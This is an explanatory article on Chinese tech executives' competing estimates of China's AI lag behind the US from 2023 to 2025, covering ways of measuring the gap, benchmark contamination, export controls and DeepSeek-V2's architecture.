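# How far behind? Chinese tech leaders' dispute over the AI gap with the United States, 2023–2025

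## What does it mean to say that China is months behind, and how can it be measured?

Between 2023 and 2025 the heads of several Chinese AI companies disagreed in public about how far their models trailed those of OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, and its American rivals. Their estimates ran from two months to two years, and some of them thought that counting time missed the point. All were talking about large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to understand and produce language. All had a stake in the answer, too:

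- Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive of the search company Baidu, was selling Ernie, the model and chatbot that Baidu launched in March 2023.
- Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security-software company 360, was building a model of his own and selling AI and security services to Chinese businesses.
- Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, started 01.AI in 2023 to build the Yi models.
- Wang Xiaochuan, who had made his name with the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan the same year and began with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
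- Liang Wenfeng ran a hedge fund and used its money to set up DeepSeek, a research lab that at first had little to sell.

OpenAI's models served as the benchmarks. The company launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a model from its GPT-3.5 series, and released the much stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Chinese companies rushed to build equivalents. *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (Global Times, 2023) cites media counts of more than 130 large language models in China by December 2023, about 40 percent of the world total. Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University who had earlier worked at Baidu's research arm, told the state newspaper's annual conference that the best of them had reached the level of GPT-3.5 but still trailed GPT-4. If he was right, the Chinese industry had needed at most 13 months to match the model behind ChatGPT.

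Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and so its supply of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Washington later tightened the controls. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reported that a January 2025 framework also covered some model weights and access to large computing facilities. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the framework. Zheng's interviewees disagreed about how well the controls work. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal considered them partly successful because China struggles to make chips cheaply and at scale, but she said many US chips still arrive through the grey market and Chinese firms can rent computing power abroad. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought the attempt to slow Chinese AI had mostly failed.

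### Four gaps under one word

The claim that China is a year behind can mean any of four things. The most natural meaning is lag, the time between a US model's release and the release of the first Chinese model that matches it. Lag concerns the past, and outsiders can at least try to measure it. Catch-up time is a forecast of how long Chinese developers still need to match a given US model.

The two can differ a lot even when one person works out both on the same scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), looks backward from Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, and finds that it matched the best US models of about five months earlier. The article also projects the Chinese trend forward, and the trend reaches the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview only in March 2027. The US company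 Anthropic had given that model to selected organisations in April 2026, so the forward-looking gap is 11 months if counted from then, or nearly eight if counted from the date of the forecast.

Mythos also shows why the gap with unreleased US models should be measured separately. Labs finish models before they sell them, and sometimes sell them late or never. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compared Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. K2.6 scored slightly higher on a popular index, which suggests a lag of under two months. The post left out Mythos. A reply objected that Anthropic already had Mythos in-house in February, and that this alone put the true gap at about six months. Outsiders can't check such an estimate at the time.

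Release dates also don't show whether a Chinese lab needed more chips, data or running time to reach the same score as a US lab. In scaling01's view, Kimi K3 needs more resources because it has 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), nearly twice the likely size of Claude Opus 4.8, and reasons less efficiently. On running costs, though, the evidence can favour China. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that testers use to compare models. But the price customers pay is a poor guide to the cost of training, and most of the figures needed to compare the labs' resources are secret.

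Mixing up lag and catch-up time can change an estimate by a year. In February 2024 Zhou Hongyi put Chinese models a year and a half from GPT-4, which was then 11 months old. If he meant lag, a Chinese model would match GPT-4 eighteen months after its release, in about September 2024. If he meant catch-up time, the eighteen months started on the day he spoke, the match would come in August 2025, and the lag would be 11 + 18 = 29 months. In general, if the forecast holds:

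lag = age of the US model on the day of the forecast + catch-up time

Catch-up time and lag are equal only when the US model is brand new. The older the model, the more catch-up time understates the lag. For example, a developer two months away from matching a two-year-old model has a lag of 26 months.

Zhou was too pessimistic on either reading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, dates the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 to May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. That is four months earlier than the lag reading implies and 15 months earlier than the catch-up reading implies. Parity means matching a particular US model, which need not be the newest. In this case the model was GPT-4, and OpenAI released GPT-4o that same month.

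### Measuring in months and in points

Epoch's date comes from its Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best predict the observed scores. For each day since 2023, it then takes the best Chinese score on the index and counts back to the last day when the best US score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

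The range is wide partly because the gap grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, then drops when one arrives. A speaker can therefore get a smaller or larger figure by choosing which week to cite. At the end of the series, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, so the gap stood at eight months and was still growing. The underlying scores are also less exact than a figure in months suggests. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, among the best Chinese models of 2025, scored 145.3 against 146.8 for o3, but its margin of error ran from about 140 to 153. That interval includes the scores of both o3-mini, from January 2025, and GPT-5.2, from December.

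Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. The best open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading US ones are closed, so this gap is a fair but imperfect proxy for China's lag.

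CAISI uses a similar statistical method on tests that it runs itself. Its evaluation of 1 May 2026 found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. In hacking skills, GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was about four months.

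CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. When it published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" in a statement carried by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. There are still reasons to trust its numbers. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to rule out errors in its set-up. Epoch, which has no such stake, also puts the gap at between four and eight months for late 2025 and 2026.

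Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures the gap as a difference in ability on a given date, not in months. It uses scores from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the series, GPT-4 scored above 1,300 points in May 2023, while the best Chinese model scored below 1,000. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 trailed the top US model by five points. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview by 39 points, 1,503 to 1,464.

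Stanford also gives that last lead as 2.7 percent, which is not very informative because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Leads are easier to understand as shares of votes. Arena scores work like chess ratings, where a lead of *d* points implies that the stronger side wins a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests. Voters therefore prefer the US model about 85 percent of the time when it leads by 300 points, about 56 percent when it leads by 39, and slightly more than half the time when it leads by five.

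Ratings of this kind can also be used to estimate the gap in months. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a threat analysis by the US security-intelligence firm Recorded Future, draws on public Elo scores (the chess-style ratings) and expert opinion to estimate that Chinese models are three to six months behind, with the lag shrinking. It was published on 8 May, only three months after the near tie of February. In between, Google had taken first place on Arena with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

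### Why the numbers disagree

Kimi K3 is a good test of the measurements because so many people judged it at once. The day after its announcement, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted K3's results with the usual estimates that China is six to 12 months behind. K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of front-end coding (building web pages). On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

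As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of those 35 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps. None tested hacking or long documents, and few tested serious mathematics. The choice of index mattered as much. Using the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, scaling01 put the model about one and a half months behind. In the same week, the same model was more than five months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index.

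A week later, NIST (2026) published a narrower check from a joint US-UK assessment of K3's hacking skills. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best US models succeeded in six and seven. A model can match the best US models at web design and still be well behind them at breaking into networks, so the size of the gap depends on which skill one cares about.

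Contamination is a less innocent source of disagreement. If test questions find their way into a model's training data, the score measures memory as well as skill. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with US models about two months old, against CAISI's eight months. CAISI's results, in percent, suggest where the other six went:

| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
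|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private set | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |

DeepSeek's model scores about as well as Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics and science questions but far worse on the two sets that its developers could not easily have trained on, which is consistent with contamination. But it also does badly on the hacking tasks, which are public (CAISI estimated that score from a subset of them). So part of the difference probably comes from the kind of work, because long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles are harder to prepare for than exam questions, whether or not any of them have leaked.

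Distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers, could also inflate scores. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, and Beijing rejects the charge. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center compared distillation to schools that teach pupils to pass tests, but she credited K3 mostly to talent, infrastructure and money. Inflated scores are not unique to Chinese models. Stanford HAI recounts the criticism that the US company Meta tuned variants of its Llama 4 model for leaderboards and may have trained on test questions, which Meta disputed.

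The split between open and closed models also distorts the comparison. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model once its weights are released, while US labs decide which of their closed models outsiders can use, and when. In scaling01's judgement, K3 appeared to catch up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. If so, the lag behind released models shrinks when US companies become more cautious about releasing them, even if Chinese developers are no closer to the best US models.

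Some measurements of the gap are in percent and others in months. The two need not conflict, though readers tend to treat them as rivals. In July 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent, down from 9 percent a month earlier. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A single gap can be expressed both ways. Epoch AI found a gap of four months between open and closed models, which was also a gap of eight points on a scale where the best models score about 160, or about 5 percent.

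## Why did Robin Li claim parity while Zhou Hongyi saw a gap of years?

In March 2023, Robin Li and Zhou Hongyi first put figures on the gap. Li said that Baidu's Ernie was one or two months behind, and Zhou said that Chinese models were two to three years behind. None of these indexes existed then, so the two men could draw only on demonstrations, their own engineers' tests and their instincts.

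At that point Li was comparing one product with ChatGPT, while Zhou was comparing a whole industry with GPT-4, which was about two weeks old, so they were not quite contradicting each other. A year later both were talking about GPT-4, and their claims conflicted. Li had announced that Ernie matched it, while Zhou put China a year and a half behind it.

### Two months or two years

Baidu launched Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 live. Li talked over a recorded video rather than giving a live demonstration, and admitted that he had found many imperfections when he tested the bot himself. Baidu's shares had risen almost 15 percent in February on news that a chatbot was coming (Fortune, 2023), but during the launch they fell by more than 10 percent at one point. *文心一言,一场中国男足式的发布会* (牧歌, 2023) compared the event to watching China's men's football team, which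 everyone expects to lose and which still disappoints.

Li explained himself in an interview that the tech outlet Founder Park published on 24 March and the web portal NetEase later reposted as *李彦宏复盘文心一言* (网易, 2026). He had set the launch date himself, despite his engineers' doubts, partly because he was due at a business forum the next day and would otherwise have had to talk about something else. Asked which version of ChatGPT Ernie matched, he said it was not as good as the best current one, but was perhaps one or two months behind.

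Li also said that about two months earlier, Ernie had trailed ChatGPT by some 40 points in an internal test, and the team thought it could fix the weaknesses in a little over a month. A month later, the team had mostly fixed them, but a second test showed a gap of 70 points because OpenAI had improved ChatGPT faster than Baidu had improved Ernie. He reckoned that by March Ernie had reached the level ChatGPT was at in January.

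So the two months were a lag, and there was no reason to expect from the same test that Baidu would close it, because a developer that loses 30 points a month never catches up. Li didn't explain the scale, and it is unclear whether his "best current version" included GPT-4, then ten days old. If it did, he was far too optimistic, since by Epoch AI's count Chinese developers took 14 months to pass that model.

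Most of this was lost in English coverage. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* quoted Li's estimate of "maybe two months at most" but left out the widening test gap. It also reported a long trial by a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, who gave Ernie 65 points out of 100 and GPT-4 90. The user found Ernie fast and better than GPT-3.5 at mathematics, but often clunky and still poor at writing code. One person's scores can't be converted into a lag in months, but they suggest that Ernie was much closer to GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4.

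Li complained to Baidu's staff on 4 May that people had taken his remark about two months somewhat out of context, according to the transcript in *李彦宏内部讲话* (2023), from the internet company Tencent (腾讯). He said he had immediately added that the figure mattered less than how long Baidu would need to make up those two months, which might be very soon or might be never. This is much more careful than the version people still repeat, because it states the lag without forecasting when Baidu would catch up.

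Li was more bullish in the rest of the speech. He said Baidu had upgraded Ernie four times since the launch and cut the cost of running it to a tenth. The lower cost helped Baidu's margins, but it didn't show that Ernie's answers were any closer to ChatGPT's. Li also argued that a company can buy compute but has to develop its own ability to innovate.

Zhou first estimated the gap after his company, 360, demonstrated its chatbot in public for the first time in late March 2023. The chatbot repeatedly gave wrong answers on stage, and Zhou explained that Chinese models were two to three years behind GPT-4 (Lv, 2023, *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*).

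On 13 June, 360 presented a new version of its model and opened it to public testing. According to Li Biao of the news site Jiemian, Zhou told the audience, "I said ChatGPT was two years ahead of domestic large models," and then took it back. He said Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5 in many respects and were gaining on GPT-4 far faster than expected. His staff used the model to produce drawings and video, and 360 presented more than 200 "digital humans", animated characters that can hold a conversation. Neither account of the event mentions test scores. The company's shares rose about 5.5 percent that day and were down 1.6 percent by noon the next day.

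At least one of Zhou's statements was badly wrong, because no industry could make up two years in under three months. Each suited him when he made it. In March he could excuse a failed demonstration by describing a large gap, and in June saying the gap was small helped him sell a product. But the claim about GPT-3.5 was not unreasonable, since Dou Dejing, speaking as an academic rather than a seller, said much the same in December.

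### Ernie 4.0 and the claim to match GPT-4

Baidu first claimed parity on 27 June 2023, two weeks after Zhou's launch, when it said that its new Ernie 3.5 had beaten ChatGPT in overall ability. South China Morning Post's *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5* reports that Baidu also made the bolder claim that Ernie outperformed GPT-4 in Chinese. This time Baidu had outside evidence, which according to Verdict came from tests that the newspaper China Science Daily had run with AGIEval and C-Eval, two benchmarks built largely from exam questions.

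In another Chinese evaluation from that month, a research centre under the state news agency Xinhua put 300 questions to the leading Chinese chatbots. Chen's *Chinese tech giant Baidu's Ernie Bot tops the ranking* reported that Ernie came first among them, and that in the section labelled IQ it beat ChatGPT 3.5 but lost to GPT-4. Together, the two tests are decent evidence that Ernie had reached the level of GPT-3.5, but the evidence that it had reached the level of GPT-4 was limited to tasks in Chinese.

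Li dropped that restriction on 17 October 2023, when he presented Ernie 4.0 at Baidu's annual conference in Beijing. The Bloomberg report in Fortune, *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023), translates him as saying that "Ernie is not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". Pan (2023), in *Baidu says AI chatbot Ernie now matches OpenAI's GPT-4*, quotes him as saying that its "generalised abilities are by no means inferior". The second version is much weaker, because it could be true even if Ernie were clearly worse at several things, any one of which would refute "in any respect".

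Li's evidence was a live demonstration, which was stronger evidence than the video in March. He asked Ernie about buying property, gave it mathematical problems and had it write a martial-arts novel. This showed that the model worked, but not that it worked as well as GPT-4, because Baidu had chosen the tasks and the demonstration didn't include GPT-4. Most people in China couldn't easily compare the two themselves, since OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT there, although Microsoft was promoting a version of Bing that ran on GPT-4. Baidu's shares fell by about 1.5 percent that day.

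Some users did compare the two. *百度文心4.0 vs OpenAI GPT-4*, an informal test with eight tasks, includes several Chinese word puzzles in which one character recurs with different meanings. Ernie got one right without explaining the individual characters, while GPT-4 explained them in detail but made two mistakes. On another, Ernie's explanation was so rough that the tester suspected luck. GPT-4 failed a riddle, about eleven uncles and a theft, that the tester thought any primary-school pupil could solve. These results are consistent with Ernie being able to compete with GPT-4 in Chinese, but they are no evidence about English and little about programming or science.

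If Li was right, Baidu had matched GPT-4 in seven months. Epoch AI dates the first Chinese model to do so another seven months later. This seriously weakens Li's claim but may not refute it, because Epoch can only rank models with enough benchmark scores and may have missed a closed model like Ernie 4.0. The verdict that Dou, a former Baidu researcher, gave two months after the launch also counts against Li.

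By March 2024 Li was making a smaller claim. He told the state broadcaster CCTV that Ernie 4.0 beat GPT-4 at Chinese tasks, such as classical poetry. He said GPT would get "totally confused" (TechNode's translation) by the *qinyuanchun*, a verse form of 114 characters in a fixed pattern, because it doesn't know whether the first line should have four words or five. Li conceded that Ernie was "a little bit behind" in English because it had trained on less English text.

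Dao Insights' *Baidu's Ernie Bot trumps ChatGPT again?* took this as a retreat from his October claim, which it was if he had really said "in any respect". The article also pointed out that Ernie struggled to write a haiku. The poetry example is plausible, but it is one task chosen by the company selling the model, and OpenAI could have chosen the haiku instead. Strict verse forms also mostly test whether a model can keep to a syllable count.

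Li had an obvious reason to want people to believe him. Since November 2023 Baidu had charged 59.90 yuan a month for Ernie 4.0, and the South China Morning Post put Baidu's revenue from generative AI in the last quarter of that year at 656 million yuan, under 2 percent of the company's total. He needed that share to grow. He also told CCTV that launching yet more models was repetitive labour and that only applications create direct value. That advice served Baidu's interests, since it already had a model and wanted others to build on it. These incentives don't make his claims false, but they are a reason to give his admissions, about English or about the 70 points, more weight than his boasts.

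### Sora and Zhou's return to pessimism

In mid-February 2024, during China's Spring Festival holidays, OpenAI presented Sora, a model that turns a written description into a realistic video of up to a minute. Sora wasn't on sale, and OpenAI first gave access to a small group of outsiders, including artists, filmmakers and "red teamers", who look for ways to misuse a system. OpenAI said it was teaching AI to understand and simulate the physical world in motion, and this ambition impressed Chinese executives more than the clips did.

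Yin Ye, head of the genomics company BGI, told his followers that Chinese companies had felt able to catch up with ChatGPT because it dealt only in text. He called Sora a "Newton moment", Feng reported in *Chinese entrepreneurs express awe and fear of OpenAI’s Sora text-to-video generator*. China had spent a year trying to match a chatbot, and OpenAI had meanwhile moved into video. Feng and Jiang, in *OpenAI’s Sora pours ‘cold water’ on China’s AI dreams*, describe further worries that US export controls were tightening and that the huge stocks of data that were supposed to be China's advantage mattered less than good training data. Within days the government agency that oversees state-owned companies urged them to embrace AI and designated ten as champions. Investors were more cheerful, and an index of 49 related Chinese companies rose by 11.9 percent on the first Monday.

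The awe at Sora was somewhat overdone. In *Sora 2 发布* (2025), OpenAI called the first Sora the "GPT-1 moment" of video, meaning an early proof that the approach worked. OpenAI shut the product down in April 2026.

Zhou reacted at once, on 16 February according to China Daily (2024). He wrote that Chinese models seemed close to GPT-3.5 but still had a gap of a year and a half with GPT-4. That figure proved too pessimistic, whether he meant how far behind they were or how long they would take to catch up. He also suspected that OpenAI was holding back something stronger, perhaps GPT-5 or a machine that learns by itself. If so, the gap "may be bigger". People often quote the year and a half without this condition, so his guess about released models looks like an estimate of OpenAI's full lead.

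Zhou's condition was reasonable, because Sora had just shown that OpenAI could be working on something important that nobody outside knew about. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-technology company iFlytek, reasoned in a similar way. He told 环球时报, the Chinese-language sister of the Global Times, that his company would reach GPT-4's current level within six months, but that the release of GPT-5 might stretch the gap to more than a year. Both men recognised that the target moves, as Li had learnt from his internal tests. But nobody outside OpenAI could check whether Zhou's condition held.

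Zhou's starting point is harder to defend. In June 2023 he had said that Chinese models were on a par with GPT-3.5, but eight months later he said they were only close to it, though they had surely not got worse. Sora seems to have changed his mood more than his information, because a video generator is very weak evidence of how well Chinese chatbots compare with GPT-4. In the same post, according to Global Times' *Sora showcases potential of AI technology* (2024), Zhou predicted that AI as capable as humans across the board might now be one or two years away, where others spoke of ten or 20.

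A week later he was more hopeful about China. On 23 February he told the Global Times (*Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US*, 2024) that China's main weakness lay in "determining the technical direction", and that once someone else had found it, Chinese companies learnt fast enough to close the gap in one or two years. He compared this to the car industry, where Japanese companies had bet on hydrogen and hybrids and Tesla on batteries. The Chinese company BYD had followed Tesla's route and now had a chance to outsell it.

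This claim, that China follows quickly but rarely leads, is different in kind from an estimate in months. It is close to the view of originality that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek later put forward. But Zhou's example doesn't fit it well. He named the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, as the original direction that China had lacked. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, so OpenAI was following someone else's direction too. OpenAI was the first to bet heavily on making such models much larger. Zhou also said that catching up is easiest when the leaders publish papers or release their code, but OpenAI had kept the design of GPT-4 secret.

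He insisted in the same interview that he had always said there was a gap, and that companies that think every day that they are far ahead will never close it. He didn't name Li. His claim about himself is fair, because in June 2023 he withdrew only his estimate of the gap's size.

Zhou's pessimism didn't hurt his business either. He said that it was difficult for now to build a general model better than GPT-4, but that Chinese companies could beat it in particular fields by training on their own data and connecting the model to their own tools. 360 was selling AI services to these companies. Unlike a seller of general chatbots, who has to say that the gap has closed, a seller of specialised ones can say that it is wide but doesn't matter much. Commercial interest may therefore explain some of the difference in tone between the two men, but it doesn't show which of them was closer to the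 truth. Epoch's date for parity with GPT-4, May 2024, falls between their estimates. It is seven months after Li announced parity and only three months after Zhou saw a gap of a year and a half.

### Li's case against test scores

In a speech to Baidu's staff in September 2024, Li gave the best argument against claims of parity that any of these executives had made. An employee asked whether there were still any barriers between large models, and Li said there were. He complained that every new model comes with a table on which it equals or beats GPT-4o, and said this doesn't prove that it has narrowed the gap with OpenAI's best. The news site Sina Technology obtained the speech, and Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) carries a translation, dated 11 September.

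One of his reasons was overfitting. A developer that wants a high rank guesses what the test will ask and trains the model to answer it, so the model's score rises faster than its ability. Two models can then rank almost equally but differ a lot in real use. He also objected to treating the gap as one number, because models differ in understanding, reasoning, memory, speed and cost. He expected the differences to grow, since there was a long way to go and only some companies would keep investing for a decade.

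Li's argument about overfitting is sound, but it proves less than he wanted. It shows that equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability, not that the gap is large. The scores overstate Chinese models' relative ability only if Chinese developers fit their models to the tests more than OpenAI does. That is plausible, because a challenger gains more from a good ranking than the leader does, but Li gave no data for it. The best evidence came later, from CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and even that is ambiguous.

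Li's criticism of benchmarks certainly applies to Baidu, and by his own standard he had never shown that Ernie matched GPT-4. The June 2023 claim rested on exam-style benchmarks, which Li was now telling his staff to distrust. He said he didn't allow his engineers to compete for rankings, yet a little over a year earlier his company had advertised its results. His criticism doesn't strictly cover the October 2023 claim, for which he relied on a demonstration rather than scores. But a demonstration is even easier to prepare for than a benchmark, since the company sets the questions.

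Li preferred to judge a model by whether it meets users' needs in real applications. That test is sensible for a business but nearly useless for measuring the gap with OpenAI, which didn't officially offer its products in China. Usage also depends on distribution, and Baidu had a search engine with hundreds of millions of users. Li also had a commercial interest in criticizing open-source models in the speech, because Baidu was selling access to a closed one. He argued that open-source models have no advantage in business because customers must run them on their own, often idle, machines, while Baidu kept its chips busy by serving many customers at once.

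Li's statements about timing seemed to conflict. He said that being 12 months ahead or 18 months behind was not that important, but that a company that could always stay six months ahead of its competitors would win, with perhaps 70 percent of the market. The statements are consistent if he meant that a lead counts only when it lasts. In that case, the gap's trend matters more than its size at any one time, which is also what he had told his staff in May 2023.

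Li's forecast of growing differences has not held up so far, at least between the leading Chinese and US models. DeepSeek-R1 had almost matched the top US models on Arena by February 2025. Li could dismiss Arena as just another ranking, but Epoch's broader index also showed no clear widening by the end of that year.

The differences within China did grow, and Baidu fell behind. In August 2026 Li told investors he was confident that Ernie would return to the first tier of models, conceding that it had dropped out. Baidu had also lost users. 刘 (2026) reports in *不怪Robin不努力* that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had more than 400 million monthly users in September, while Baidu's most popular AI app had 8.5 million and ranked tenth.

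## Is the real gap one of time or of original research?

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek thought that measuring the gap in months and years missed its cause. He told Waves (暗涌), an outlet of the Chinese business-news site 36Kr, that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", the best-known line of an interview published on 17 July 2024. English versions of the interview include Yu's *Unveiling DeepSeek* (2024) and the annotated translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

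Just before this line, Liang had said that "we often say" China is one or two years behind, and he didn't dispute it. The Chinese text in CGTN (2025) contains the same concession. Quoted alone, the line sounds as if he rejected estimates in years. The interviewer had asked what larger thing he was betting on, since a technical lead in large models seldom lasts. Liang answered that China would remain a follower unless it started doing original work. He was explaining why the gap would persist, not giving a new estimate of its size.

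### Why a follower can't lead

Most Chinese AI companies built products on the architecture of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Liang thought this made sense for a company in a hurry to launch an application. But he judged Llama's design to be two generations behind the world's best in efficiency, so companies that copied it started at a disadvantage.

He considered this an old habit. For thirty years Chinese companies had waited at home for Moore's law to bring better hardware every 18 months, and now they were treating the scaling law, the rule that models improve predictably with more compute and data, the same way. Yet both depended on the work of engineers, mostly in the West. A company that waits for others' results can get faster at copying them, but it can't start until someone else has gone first. Its lag is the time it needs to find out how a new model works and rebuild it, which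 can shrink but never become a lead.

That is true almost by definition, but few companies only imitate. Even OpenAI built on Google's transformer. Liang's argument therefore also depends on the claim that Chinese companies don't develop borrowed ideas far enough to get ahead, and his evidence for this was mainly his impression of the industry.

He thought China had enough capital, since ByteDance and Tencent made large profits, but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He said that when ChatGPT appeared, investors and big companies decided the gap was too wide and turned to applications. DeepSeek tried to work differently. The team for its V2 model consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students, and included nobody who had returned from abroad. Any member could use the company's chips without asking for approval.

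Asked about raising funds, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. This is consistent with his diagnosis that low confidence keeps companies from attempting original research, since the bans limit a company that does attempt it. But his own position was unusual. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which Waves said no other Chinese company outside the tech giants could match. Capital probably seems less important to him than to the founder of a start-up who has to raise it.

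He also stood to gain from this argument, because DeepSeek was hiring and he told Waves that hard problems attract the best people. But he didn't invent it to promote V2. In May 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) already described DeepSeek's goal as investigating human-level AI as well as replicating ChatGPT.

### Four times the compute

Liang gave only one estimate of the gap in numbers. He reckoned that the best Chinese developers might need twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model structure and training methods were weaker. They might also get half as much out of their data, so that they needed twice as much of it, and processing the extra data takes compute too. The two handicaps multiply, because a developer with both runs a process that is half as efficient on twice the data:

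2 × 2 = 4 times the compute for the same result

If a US lab trained a model on 10,000 chips in 30 days, a Chinese lab would need 40,000 of the same chips to finish in the same time, or 120 days with 10,000. Export controls therefore hurt more, since they restrict chips for developers who already need more of them. This need also explains why Liang cared so much about architecture, because better methods can partly replace the chips he couldn't buy.

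Liang's factor of four is closer to an estimate in years than he implied. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor *g* each year, a fourfold handicap equals log 4 / log *g* years, which is two years if *g* is 2 and one year if *g* is 4. For plausible rates of progress, this is close to the "one or two years" that he thought beside the point. A lab could also remove the handicap by copying better methods, without inventing anything.

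The estimate is very rough. Liang said "might" about both factors, and he couldn't know how efficiently OpenAI trained its models. Because the factors are multiplied together, errors in them compound. The total would be 2.25 if each factor were 1.5, and 9 if each were 3.

### What was new in DeepSeek-V2

DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 at a price so low that it set off a price war. According to Waves, running the model cost one yuan per million tokens (words or parts of words), about a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit at its price. Two changes to the model's architecture made the low price possible, and they were his best evidence that a Chinese company could do original work.

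One was multi-head latent attention, or MLA. A language model writes one token at a time, looking back at all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In the usual design, the model has many "attention heads" that look back in parallel, each with its own keys and values. These take up a lot of memory when the text is long. Earlier designs saved memory by making the heads share keys and values, but this made the models somewhat worse. MLA compresses the keys and values into one short list of numbers and stores only that.

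The saving follows from the formulas in Wang and Kantarcioglu's *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). With *n* heads and *d* numbers per head, the usual design stores 2*nd* numbers per token in each layer. With MLA, V2 stores 4.5*d*, including a small extra key that records the token's position. That is 2.25/*n* of the usual memory, or about 7 percent for a model with 32 heads. Waves gave a range of 5 to 13 percent.

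The other change was to the mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks, called experts. DeepSeek cut the experts into smaller pieces and used more of them at once, with the same amount of computation. If two of 16 experts work on each token, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is cut into four, eight of 64 can work on each token, and there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations. DeepSeek also kept some experts active for every token to hold common knowledge, so that the others could specialise.

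Mixtures of experts were an established design, and MLA was one of several attempts to solve the same memory problem. It is not entirely clear why MLA works so well. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat the usual design, which surprised Wang and Kantarcioglu because compression should lose information. They suspect that the gain came from a change in how the model tracks word order, which DeepSeek hadn't tested separately.

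Liang called V2 "quite ordinary" by American standards and said people in Silicon Valley were surprised only because a Chinese company had joined in as a contributor. The development of MLA does support his diagnosis, though. A young researcher surveyed how attention designs had evolved and thought of an alternative, and a team then spent months making it work. An AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have dropped such an idea early for lack of confidence. But MLA is one success, and nobody knows how many similar projects at other companies failed.

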